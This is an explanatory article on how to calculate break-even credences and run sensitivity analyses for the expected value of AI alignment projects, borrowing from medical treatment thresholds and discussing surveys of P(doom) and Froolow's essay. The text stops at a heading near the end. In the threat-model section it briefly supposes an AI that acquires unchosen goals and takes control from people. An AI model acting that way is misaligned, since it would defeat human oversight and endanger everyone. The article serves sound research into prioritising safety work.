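# Break-even credences and sensitivity analysis for the value of alignment projects

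## How a break-even credence is calculated

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. An alignment project is a single piece of that research, such as a new training method or a technique for detecting when a model is lying. Funders and researchers support these projects largely because they expect them to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. Whether a project does so depends on how the catastrophe would come about, and researchers disagree about that. The same project can be very valuable if one account of the danger is correct but harmful if a different account is.

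The expected value of an alignment project is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Each is the size of the effect multiplied by a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The break-even credence is the credence in the favorable account at which the two are equal and the project's expected value changes from negative to positive. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the same algebra for deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease.

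### Threat models and the probability of catastrophe

A threat model is a specific account of how advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, loosely describe one as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides from his time at the AI company DeepMind, says a threat model should have two parts. The development model explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and the risk model explains how that system causes an existential catastrophe. Shah added that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either, so a number put on a threat model may refer to only a rough outline.

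The value of an alignment technique can depend on which threat model is right. In one threat model, developers train a system by gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's internal numbers), the system ends up with goals nobody chose, and it takes control away from people once it can. In another, the system does exactly what its owner wants, and the owner is a would-be dictator or a terrorist. A technique that gives people fine control over an AI system's behavior would address the root cause of the first threat, but it would make the system more useful to the owner in the second.

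*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses this tradeoff at length. It argues that some current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though whether alignment efforts will do so is an empirical question. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives a related warning about people who deliberately misuse alignment methods. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop, and the second explains that the stakes of misalignment rise as AI systems act with more autonomy and less human oversight. This judgment depends on how the two risks are weighted, so a reader checking it would want to know how probable each threat model would have to be to reverse it.

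A credence in a threat model differs from the probability of catastrophe, often written P(doom), and most published numbers are estimates of P(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* of February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 percent to human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. These figures don't show which threat model each person had in mind, so two people who both answer 25 percent can hold opposite views of the same alignment project. When the same attendees were asked where more resources should go, 73 percent wanted more for the danger of humans seizing power with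 the help of AI, while the group leaned slightly towards less for takeover by misaligned AI. Part of that difference must reflect how crowded each area already is, because the question was about changes from current levels.

Thresholds can also be calculated for the probability of catastrophe itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers a way to quantify how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth in consumption and well-being. Such a threshold can't be used to determine whether a given project raises or lowers that risk.

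An older survey, the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* of August 2020, comes closer to what the break-even calculation needs. In it, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated the probability of five scenarios, plus a catch-all for anything else, given that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. The median estimates were between 10 and 12.5 percent for the five scenarios and 20 percent for the catch-all. Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70 percent or more, while 96 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least one scenario.

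Even these answers are not quite credences in a threat model, because a threat model may describe the danger correctly and people may still avert the catastrophe. The difference can change the sign of a project's estimated value. Suppose someone thinks two threat models are equally likely to be right, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent if the first is right and 10 percent if the second is. (These numbers are invented for illustration, as are all later numbers that do not come from a medical study.) Their credence in the second threat model is 50 percent. But if a catastrophe occurs, the probability that it came by the second route is only 25 percent, since that route contributes 5 percentage points of the total 20 percent risk. A project that helps only under the second threat model, and breaks even at a credence of one third, therefore looks good if the calculation uses 50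 percent and bad if it uses 25 percent. The right figure is 50 percent, the credence that the threat model correctly describes the danger, whether or not the catastrophe follows.

### The formula for two cases

Let A be the threat model under which the project helps, and let p be a person's credence in A. If A is right, the project gains an amount B. If A is wrong, it loses an amount H. The person's credence that A is wrong is 1 − p, so the expected value of the project is

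value = pB − (1 − p)H

The first term is the benefit term and the second is the harm term. At the break-even point they are equal, so pB = (1 − p)H. Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) = H, and therefore

break-even credence = H / (B + H)

B and H can be in any unit, such as percentage points of catastrophe probability, as long as both use the same one. Suppose the project would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 if A is right, so that B = 10, and raise it from 10 percent to 15 if A is wrong, so that H = 5. The break-even credence is then 5/(10 + 5), or one third. A person with a credence of 50 percent in A would expect a gain of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points from the project, while a person with a credence of 20 percent would expect a loss of 4 − 2 = 2 points. Someone with a credence of exactly one third would put the probability of catastrophe at 13.3 percent with or without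 the project.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by H gives 1/(1 + B/H), so the break-even credence depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. A project whose benefit is nine times its possible harm breaks even at a credence of 10 percent. If the benefit and harm are equal, it breaks even at 50 percent, and if the possible harm is four times the benefit, it breaks even at 80 percent. In betting terms, the odds on A, p to 1 − p, have to be better than H to B.

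Applying the rule does not require a precise p. Someone who is sure only that A is more likely than not can approve a project that breaks even at one third. The rule is harder to apply when the person's credence is close to the threshold, when it is a range that includes the threshold, or when B and H are themselves guesses.

### Costs and failures

Projects also use up things that have nothing to do with which threat model is right: money, computing time, and the other work the same researchers would have done. Call this fixed cost c and express it in the same unit as B and H. The expected value becomes pB − (1 − p)H − c, and the break-even credence is

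(H + c) / (B + H)

With B = 10, H = 5 and c = 1, the threshold rises from one third to 6/15, or 40 percent. It reaches 100 percent when c equals B, and if c is larger than B, no credence in A can justify the project. The same expression covers research that is useless but harmless if A is wrong. In that case H is zero and the threshold is c/B, here 10 percent, because the project still has a cost.

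Most research has no effect, but this doesn't change the break-even credence if a failure removes both the benefit and the harm. Let q be the chance that the project has any effect. The expected value is then q × (pB − (1 − p)H). As long as q is above zero, this has the same sign as the part in brackets, so the break-even credence stays at H/(B + H). If q is 10 percent, the person who had an expected gain of 2.5 points now has one of 0.25, and still has reason to favor the project. A low chance of having any effect is therefore, on its own, neither an argument against a risky project nor a defense of one.

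This result has two limits. The first is that it omits the fixed cost c, which applies whether or not the research succeeds. Including c makes the threshold (H + c/q)/(B + H). With c = 1, the threshold rises to 47 percent when q is one half and to 100 percent when q is one tenth.

The second limit is that failure may affect benefit and harm unequally. Suppose the benefit arrives only if a method works on the most advanced future systems, while the harm arrives as soon as it works on present ones. Let s be the chance that the benefit materializes if A is right, and t the chance that the harm materializes if A is wrong. The break-even credence becomes tH/(sB + tH). With t = 1 and s = 1/2, the threshold in the example rises from one third to 5/(5 + 5), or one half. Similarly, a drug may fail to treat a patient's illness but still cause side effects. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold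 analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, generalize the medical formula to treatments that sometimes fail, deriving the threshold as a function of the probability of success.

### Net values, and when no threshold exists

All of these cases fit a single form. Write v_A for the project's net value if A is right, with every cost and side effect included, and v_B for its net value if A is wrong. (The B in v_B stands for the rival threat model; it is not the benefit B.) The expected value is p × v_A + (1 − p) × v_B, which is zero at

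break-even credence = −v_B / (v_A − v_B)

Putting in v_A = B − c and v_B = −H − c brings back the formula with a fixed cost.

The general form is useful mainly for showing when no break-even credence exists. An expected value is a weighted average, so it always lies between v_A and v_B, and it can equal zero at a credence strictly between 0 and 1 only if one of them is positive and the other negative. If a project is worth +10 under A and +2 otherwise, the formula returns −25 percent. Values of −4 and −6 return 300 percent. Neither result is a possible credence. The first project is good whichever threat model is right, and the second is bad either way, so a dispute over threat models cannot change what to do about either project.

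If v_A is positive and v_B is negative, a person should favor the project when their credence is above the threshold. If the signs are reversed, they should favor it when their credence is below the threshold.

A common mistake is to use the gross benefit instead of the net benefit. Suppose a project reduces risk by 15 points if A is right but also does 5 points of damage in every case. The net benefit B is 10 if A is right, the net harm H is 5 otherwise, and the break-even credence in A is 5/(10 + 5), or one third. Using 15 for B gives 5/(15 + 5), or 25 percent, which would lead to approving the project too readily.

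### Three threat models

The phrase "if A is wrong" lumps together everything else that could be true. Often that is too coarse. Take a project with a net value of +10 under a first threat model, −6 under a second and −1 under a third. Let a be the credence in the first and b the credence in the second, which leaves 1 − a − b for the third. The expected value is

10a − 6b − (1 − a − b) = 11a − 5b − 1

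and the project is worth doing when

a > (1 + 5b) / 11

The break-even points now form a line instead of a single credence, because the value of *a* at which the sign reverses depends on *b*.

| Credence in the second threat model (b) | Credence in the first needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 18.2% |
| 40% | 27.3% |
| 60% | 36.4% |

The line ends at b = 62.5 percent and a = 37.5 percent, where the third threat model has zero credence. The two-case formula gives the same value for a, 6/(10 + 6).

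Two people can now disagree about the project's value even if they give the same credence to the first threat model, the one the project is meant for. If both give it 25 percent, someone who gives the second threat model 20 percent and the third 55 percent gets an expected value of +0.75, while someone who gives the second 50 percent and the third 25 percent gets −0.75.

The H in the two-case formula is therefore an average loss over all the ways A could be wrong, weighted by how likely each is, so it already depends on credences. If the credence outside the first threat model splits evenly between the other two, the average loss is 3.5 and the project breaks even at 3.5/13.5, about 26 percent. If it splits one to four in favor of the milder third threat model, the average loss is 2 and the project breaks even at 2/12, about 17 percent. A quoted break-even credence is incomplete without a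 statement of what H averages over.

The same reasoning extends to any number of threat models. The expected value is the sum of each credence multiplied by its net value, and the project is worth doing in expectation if that sum is positive. With four threat models, the break-even line becomes a plane. Finding values to put in also gets harder. In the 2020 survey, the catch-all category had a higher median than any named scenario, and most of the alternatives that respondents described in it had no public write-up. A modeler has to give that category a net value, even if the value is zero.

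### The treatment threshold in medicine

Pauker and Kassirer (1975) considered a doctor who must decide on a treatment before the diagnosis is certain. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions of that article in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (1999). The patient either has one particular illness or does not, and an effective treatment exists. Treatment gives a patient with the illness a finite benefit. It also imposes a finite burden, such as the risk of a complication, which is the same whether or not the patient has the illness.

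There are then four possible outcomes, and the doctor assigns each a utility, a number for how good it is. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the derivation. B is the utility of treating a patient who has the disease minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated. H is the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated minus the utility of treating that patient. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H). This is the break-even credence, with "the patient has the disease" in place of "threat model A is right."

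Thresholds in practice range from very low to very high, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example of each. Malaria can kill quickly, so a clinician may treat for it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a clinician wants to be nearly certain a suspicious spot on a lung is cancer before starting it.

Five years later, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, where the test is worth its risks. An alignment counterpart would be research that finds out which threat model is right before anyone commits to the project. However, calculating the two thresholds requires data on how reliable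 the test is, and nobody has such data for a test of threat models.

Medicine does have data for B and H themselves. Djulbegovic and colleagues take theirs from a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug against blood clots. The patients had completed 6 or 12 months of treatment for an earlier clot, and investigators randomly assigned them to rivaroxaban or a placebo. Clots came back in 42 of 594 patients on placebo (7.1 percent) and in 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3 percent), a relative reduction of 81.2 percent. The drug also added a risk of bleeding, which Djulbegovic and colleagues put at 4.8 percent. Everyone who takes the drug runs that risk, so it enters the formula the way a fixed cost does.

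They use these figures mainly to expose a mistake that also applies to AI. Suppose a doctor counts a returning clot as the disease and also counts the avoided clot as the benefit. The threshold is then 4.8/5.8, or 83 percent, so the doctor would treat only patients who are at least 83 percent likely to have another clot. No guideline recommends this. The calculation counts the chance of a clot twice, once as the probability of disease and once inside the 5.8-point benefit. The remedy is to define the disease as the predisposition to clots, which these patients certainly have, and to ask how high the risk of recurrence must be for treatment to be worthwhile. That threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 percent, which is below the placebo group's 7.1 percent.

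A threat model corresponds to the predisposition, and the catastrophe to the clot. The project described earlier cuts the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent if A is right and adds 5 points if A is wrong, so a person with 50 percent credence in A expects a gain of 2.5 points. Suppose the person instead sets p to the probability that a catastrophe happens by way of A, which is half of 20 percent, or 10 percent. The sum becomes 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5, an expected loss of 3.5 points. This makes a good project look bad because it counts the 20 percent risk twice, once in p and once in B.

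Even with trial data, the medical threshold depends on how bad a bleed is judged to be compared with a clot. The 5.9 percent figure assumes they are equally bad. According to research that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3 percent. The formula is a standard for decisions, but it only roughly describes how people make them. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practicing physicians, six case descriptions with varying ratios of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio fell, as the threshold model predicts. But a model that combines calculation with intuition and regret matched individual choices better than the expected-value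 threshold did, even though the researchers had stated the correct threshold before the first case of each disease.

For alignment, the larger gap is in the measurements. The rivaroxaban investigators could count outcomes in about 600 treated patients and about 600 untreated ones. No one can repeat history with and without an alignment project, and the catastrophe in question has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. B and H have to come from argument, analogy and the opinions of people who often work on the project. Pauker and Kassirer did not think a doctor needed exact values for benefit, cost and probability before using their method. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, the 1975 article included a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion holds when the inputs vary.

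## Why small errors matter when benefit and harm nearly cancel

Rough estimates are good enough when a project's benefit is much larger than its possible harm. Suppose a project has B = 100, H = 10 and p = 0.5. The benefit term is 50 and the harm term is 5, so the expected value is 45. If B is really 95, the expected value falls to 42.5, which is too small a change to affect the decision.

If H rises to 96 and everything else stays the same, the benefit term is still 50, but the harm term is 48, so the expected value is only 2. The break-even credence, H/(B + H), is 96/196, or 0.49. If B is really 95, the benefit term drops to 47.5 and the expected value becomes −0.5, so the same 5 percent error that made no difference to the first project changes the sign of the second.

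The second project's benefit and harm terms nearly cancel, because both are much larger than the difference between them. This project is the example from here on.

### How errors grow

If the benefit term is 50 and the harm term is 48, the net value is 2. A 1 percent error in the benefit term is then an error of 0.5, which is 25 percent of the net value. The magnification is the term divided by the net value, which is 50/2 = 25 for the benefit term and 48/2 = 24 for the harm term. It grows without limit as the two terms get closer together.

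The expected value is even more sensitive to the credence p, because p appears in both terms. Raising p increases the benefit term and shrinks the harm term, so each percentage point changes the expected value by (B + H)/100, or 1.96. If someone says 50 percent but would say 49 on another day, that difference removes nearly all of the project's expected value. At 45 percent the expected value is −7.8 and at 55 percent it is +11.8, and few people can honestly claim to know their credence in a threat model to within 5 points.

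Small errors do little damage here, even when they reverse the sign. If B is 95, approving the project loses 0.5 in expectation compared with rejecting it. But errors in B and H are probably much larger than 5 percent. If B is half of what the funder believed, the expected value is −23.

Programmers meet the same problem when a computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers. A calculator that keeps five digits stores the square roots of 10,001 and 10,000 both as 100.00, so it gives their difference as zero. The correct answer is about 0.005. Each stored root is accurate to within 0.005 percent, but the rounding error is about as large as the difference between the roots. Programmers can avoid this error by rewriting the formula without the subtraction. The difference between the two roots equals 1 divided by their sum, which the same calculator computes as 1/200, almost exactly the correct answer.

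Something similar is sometimes possible for an alignment project. Suppose the benefit and the harm are both proportional to the number of companies that adopt a technique. If we estimate them separately, both estimates include the uncertainty about adoption. It is better to estimate the net value per company and then multiply by the number of companies, because an error in that number can't change the sign of the total. This only helps with factors that the benefit and the harm share.

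### Varying one input, then two

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The analysis here lowers and raises each input by 20 percent.

| Input | Net value, input 20% lower | Net value, input 20% higher | Sign reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 100 | −8.0 | +12.0 | 96 |
| H = 96 | +11.6 | −7.6 | 100 |
| p = 0.5 | −17.6 | +21.6 | 0.49 |

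All three inputs can reverse the sign, and p has about twice the effect of either of the others. The last column is often the most useful because readers can compare it with their own doubts without first agreeing that 20 percent is the right amount to vary the inputs.

A two-way grid changes two inputs together. The one below varies B and p and keeps H at 96.

| | B = 80 | B = 100 | B = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
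| p = 0.4 | −25.6 | −17.6 | −9.6 |
| p = 0.5 | −8.0 | +2.0 | +12.0 |
| p = 0.6 | +9.6 | +21.6 | +33.6 |

Small errors in B change the sign only in the middle row. At a credence of 0.4, B would have to reach 144 for the project to break even, and at 0.6 it could fall to 64 and the project would still break even. Two people with those credences don't need to agree on the exact size of the benefit unless one of them thinks the estimate is off by more than a third.

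A sensitivity analysis can reveal a change of sign only if the model allows one. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, models an action that cuts extinction risk by some fraction. It varies the future path of the risk, the growth in the value of the future, and how long the action's effect lasts, from one to 2,000 years. Muñoz Morán notes that the fraction could be negative, for example if an action contributed to political instability and made nuclear war more likely, but considers only non-negative values. The results can therefore show how much a helpful action is worth under many assumptions, but not whether the action is helpful.

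### The case against one-at-a-time analysis

Statisticians have long criticized the one-at-a-time method, but it remains very common. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed the most-cited recent papers on sensitivity analysis in 19 subject areas. They kept 280 of the 324 papers they looked at. By their count, 42 percent failed the elementary requirement to properly explore the possible combinations of inputs.

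Their main argument is geometric and comes from an earlier paper by Saltelli and Annoni, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. The possible inputs to a three-input model form a cube, in which each point is one combination of values. An analyst who starts from the center and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points the analyst reaches lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25 percent of the equivalent cube, so the method leaves more than 99.75 percent of the combinations unexplored.

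In the one-at-a-time table, the invented project's net value ranges from −17.6 to +21.6. If all three inputs are 20 percent off in the unfavorable direction, the net value is −37.1, and if all three are 20 percent off in the favorable direction, it is +41.3. This range is twice as wide as the one in the table.

But the geometry makes the problem look worse than it is for a model this simple. Saltelli and colleagues accept the one-at-a-time method for linear models, in which each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The break-even model isn't linear, because it multiplies p by B and by H, but it is nearly linear over this range. Adding the three unfavorable changes from the table predicts a worst case of −37.2, and the true worst case is −37.1.

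Adding up the effects of changing one input at a time fails badly for models that multiply many uncertain factors. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability of 60 percent, so that its overall probability is 4.7 percent. Halving the probability of any one step lowers the total by 2.3 points, to 2.3 percent. Subtracting six such drops from 4.7 percent would give about minus 9 percent, which is impossible. Halving all six actually gives 0.07 percent. Many models of AI risk have this form, and their one-at-a-time results deserve much less trust.

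### Simulation, and errors that move together

Simulation accounts for combinations of extreme values by giving every uncertain quantity a distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose the benefit term has a mean of 50, the harm term has a mean of 48, and each has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean. (In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) If both terms are normal and their errors are independent, the net value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 20.8. It is positive in about 54 percent of draws, and 90 percent of draws fall between −32 and +36.

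Independence is a strong assumption, because a technique that turns out to be more powerful than expected may help more under one threat model and do more damage under the other. The errors in benefit and harm are then positively correlated and partly cancel when harm is subtracted from benefit. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the net value falls to 6.6, and the net value is positive in about 62 percent of draws. With a correlation of exactly 1, the sign would almost never change, for the same reason that an error in the number of adopting companies can't change it.

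The correlation can also be negative. An error in p pushes the two terms in opposite directions, because any credence taken from one threat model goes to the other. At a correlation of −0.9, the standard deviation is 28.7 and 53 percent of draws are positive. A modeler who specifies the two terms separately and gives no correlation implicitly assumes it is zero. In this example, that assumption can make the spread more than three times too wide, or somewhat too narrow.

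Saltelli and colleagues would call all of this uncertainty analysis. They reserve "sensitivity analysis" for finding which inputs cause the uncertainty, although they note that economists often use the term for both. A standard measure of an input's contribution is the first-order sensitivity index, which is the share of the output's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that would disappear, on average, if the analyst fixed that input at its true value.

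If B, H and p in the invented project vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 percent of its central value, the variance of the net value is 584. The credence p accounts for 66 percent of that variance, B for 17 percent and H for 16 percent. The remaining 1 percent or so comes from interactions, which are effects that appear only when two inputs change together. The ranking is the same as in the one-at-a-time table, but these indices also work for models with many inputs and strong interactions. An index can be read as a share of the variance only if the inputs are independent, so correlation is a problem here too.

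Although p is itself a probability, a distribution for p can represent where the person's credence might end up after further evidence. One use of sensitivity analysis, according to the position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis*, is to identify which new data would reduce uncertainty the most. By that standard, the most useful evidence to collect for this project would be about the threat models.

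However, variance is only an indirect guide to what a decision-maker needs to know. Doubt about whether a project will have any effect can account for most of the variance in its value. But if there is no fixed cost, this doubt does not affect the sign of that value, so resolving it would not help anyone decide whether the project is good. Resolving it could still help someone choose between two good projects.

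### The chance of a positive value and the expected value

The project has a 50 percent chance of doing good, which is the credence that threat model A is right. The 54 percent from the simulation is instead the share of draws in which the project's value, averaged over both threat models, was above zero. The project will actually gain about 100 or lose about 96, and the gain of 2 is only the average of those two outcomes.

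The share of positive draws is also the wrong test for going ahead. If the distribution of net value is symmetric, a positive mean implies that more than half of the draws are positive, but this can fail if the distribution is skewed. Suppose the harm term is exactly 48 and the benefit term follows a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that can't be negative) with a mean of 50 and a median of 30. The expected value is still +2, but the net value is positive in only about 32 percent of draws. Most draws show a loss, and a few very large benefits outweigh them. Anyone who wants to maximize expected value should still favor the project, but reporting only that it "fails in two thirds of simulations" would give the opposite impression.

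*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows this disagreement in a real analysis. Its author, who posts as Froolow and has a background in health economics, estimated the probability that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can). Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest.

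Froolow started from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 model, in which a catastrophe requires six steps to happen in sequence. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the steps before it. The typical answers ranged from 57 percent, for the AI's power growing to the point where it disempowers humanity, to 97 percent, for strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six typical answers gives 18.7 percent. When the same people were asked directly for the overall probability, the typical answer was 23.2 percent.

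The analysis then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the question of why humans have seen no alien civilizations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51 percent of the products were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were at 50 percent or higher.

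The skew comes from multiplying the answers together. Four answers of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and no later answer can raise the product, because even the highest possible answer, 100 percent, leaves it unchanged. Low answers therefore lower the result much more than high answers can raise it. Froolow ran the same procedure on Carlsmith's own estimates with random changes of at most 1 percent, and the skew disappeared, so it depends on the respondents disagreeing widely.

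Froolow summarized the simulation with the geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6 percent. The median was just under 3 percent and the ordinary mean was 9.65 percent. The choice of summary mattered because the Future Fund, which ran the contest Froolow originally wrote the essay for, had given 3 percent as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction. The geometric mean and the median were below that figure, while the ordinary mean was about three times as high.

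In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter argued that a funder should average probabilities using the ordinary mean rather than the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1 percent or 49 percent, and you think the two are equally likely. The bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The ordinary mean of the two chances is 25 percent, which gives an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9 percent, which would lead you to refuse the bet. The commenter was right about decisions like this, because expected value weights each outcome by its probability, and only the ordinary mean does that. The geometric mean may still be a good way to combine several people's forecasts.

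Froolow replied that either average was defensible and that the essay's main point was the distribution. Another commenter pointed out that finding the ordinary mean didn't require a simulation. When the draws for different steps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, and multiplying the ordinary means of the survey answers gives 9.74 percent. The small difference from 9.65 percent is due to missing answers. Froolow also admitted changing the method of averaging partway through the survey table. The 18.7 percent came from multiplying the geometric means for each step, so the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent is partly due to the change of average and not only to uncertainty.

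Correlation is a bigger problem, and Froolow named it as one of the main weaknesses. Picking each step's probability from a different person loses the correlation between one person's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 20 percent for all six steps and a pessimist gives 90 percent. Their overall probabilities are close to zero and 53 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. Mixing their answers at random produces a mean of 55 percent for each step and under 3 percent overall. This effect seems to be present in the survey to some extent, since multiplying each respondent's own answers together and averaging in Froolow's way gives 2.3 percent instead of 1.6 percent, although missing answers may account for part of the gap.

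When Froolow dropped a few extreme answers, the figure also rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent. So the simulation supports the modest conclusion that when opinions about a chain of steps vary widely, many results are low and a few are very high. It only weakly supports the claim that the risk is probably under 3 percent, because that claim assumes that the answers are independent and that the chain correctly describes the danger.

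### What it is worth to learn which threat model is right

Froolow's main recommendation was that funders spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. According to the essay, this information could save trillions of dollars on protective infrastructure that nobody would need to build. For a single project and two threat models, we can calculate the value of information exactly.

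Suppose a person could learn for certain whether A is right before deciding. If A is right they would go ahead and gain B, and if A is wrong they would decline and lose nothing. Before learning the answer, they expect pB from this policy. Without the information, they go ahead only if the expected value is positive, and so expect either pB − (1 − p)H or zero, whichever is larger. The difference between the two is the value of the information:

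- If the project looks good, the value of the information is pB − (pB − (1 − p)H) = (1 − p)H, the harm term. Learning the truth lets the person avoid the harm.
- If the project looks bad, the value of the information is pB − 0 = pB, the benefit term. Learning the truth lets the person collect a benefit they would otherwise have passed up.

In both cases, the value of learning which threat model is right equals the smaller of the two terms. For the invented project, that value would be 48, which is 24 times the net value of 2 from going ahead immediately.

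| Credence in A | Net value of going ahead | Value of learning whether A is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −76.4 | 10.0 |
| 30% | −37.2 | 30.0 |
| 49% (break-even) | 0 | 49.0 |
| 70% | +41.2 | 28.8 |
| 90% | +80.4 | 9.6 |

As p rises, the benefit term rises and the harm term falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at the break-even credence. Someone at that point is indifferent between the options, so learning the truth is certain to help them choose. The information is worth little to someone far from that point, because they would probably make the same decision after learning it. For the same reason, Pauker and Kassirer's doctor should order a test only when the probability falls in a range around the treatment threshold.

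Knowing B and H precisely would be worth much less than knowing which threat model is right. In the simulation with independent errors, learning the exact values of B and H alone is worth about 7. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is worth about 2. It is therefore less valuable for a funder to refine the estimates of B and H than to investigate p.

The figure of 48 is a ceiling, because it assumes a study that gives a certain answer. A realistic study would only shift the credence. If it is equally likely to move p to 0.4 or 0.6, the person declines in the first case and expects to gain 21.6 in the second, for an average of 10.8. Subtracting the 2 they expected without the study leaves 8.8. If the study can move p only to 0.495 or 0.505, both results are above the break-even credence, so the decision stays the same and the study is worth nothing.

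Even a study that will probably fail can be worth waiting for. Suppose that if we wait, we lose the project unless the study settles the question. Waiting then gives up an expected gain of 2 for a chance at an expected gain of 50. Before counting the cost of the study, waiting is better if the chance of success is above 4 percent.

But a large value of information does not show that the information is available. One commenter on the essay made a related point about spreading a single probability over several possible worlds. A 10 percent risk can be described as an even chance of 9.9 or 10.1 percent, or as an even chance of 1 or 19 percent. Both descriptions imply the same overall risk, and a person can act on the second only if it corresponds to something real that they can find out or change. In Froolow's own analogy, the buyer of a house with a 10 percent chance of fire each year hears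 from a builder that the chance is 50 percent if a certain electrician wired the house and about 1 percent otherwise. The buyer can then find out who did the wiring and either replace it or stop worrying.

Threat models may offer no such check. If two of them predict the same behavior from every AI system that exists today, no experiment on those systems can shift anyone's credence between them. Learning which is right would still be worth 48, but every feasible study is worth zero, so the project is still worth only 2 to the funder. A fixed cost of 2 would reduce that to zero, and an alternative with a dependable gain of 3 would be a better use of the same researchers. Whether an unstable credence is itself a reason to keep investigating is disputed.

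## Two public calculators of the value of AI safety work

Two web calculators let people estimate the value of AI safety work using their own numbers. Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023, and a first-year university student published a career calculator in 2026. Only the 2023 model allows for projects that backfire, so the 2026 calculator can't show that a project does harm.

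### How the Rethink Priorities model works

The 2023 model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk on a single scale, the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they save per $1,000. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and a computer draws values from those ranges 150,000 times. For a project against AI misalignment, each run goes roughly like this:

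1. The computer draws whether the project has any effect.
2. If it does, the computer draws whether the effect is good or bad.
3. A good effect lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe for a few decades, and a bad effect raises it.
4. The computer works out whether a catastrophe happens with the project and whether one happens without it.
5. If the project made the difference, the run counts the years of human life gained or lost, by default up to the year 3023.

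Most runs end at zero, because either no catastrophe happens or one happens regardless of the project.

In its written account of the model, Rethink Priorities says that AI projects have a "nontrivial chance" of raising risk by default, but it doesn't give the number. People who tried the web version posted its settings. They reported a 97.3 percent chance of no effect for an AI misalignment "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion, and a 96.4 percent chance for a small-scale project. In both cases, any effect had a 70 percent chance of being good and a 30 percent chance of being bad.

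The size of the bad effect is less clear. One user described it as 30 percent of the size of the good effect, while another description could mean that a backfire raises the total probability of extinction by 30 percent. The first reading fits the other settings better. In the forum discussion that Rethink Priorities hosted, a user quoted the small-scale project as cutting existential risk by at most 0.0055 percentage points (0.000055). If the risk of extinction were 1 percent, a 30 percent rise would add 0.3 percentage points, about 55 times the largest reduction the project could achieve, and the project would look very harmful. But another user found both AI projects about as cost-effective as a project against natural disasters, so their estimated values must have been positive.

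### The break-even point in the model

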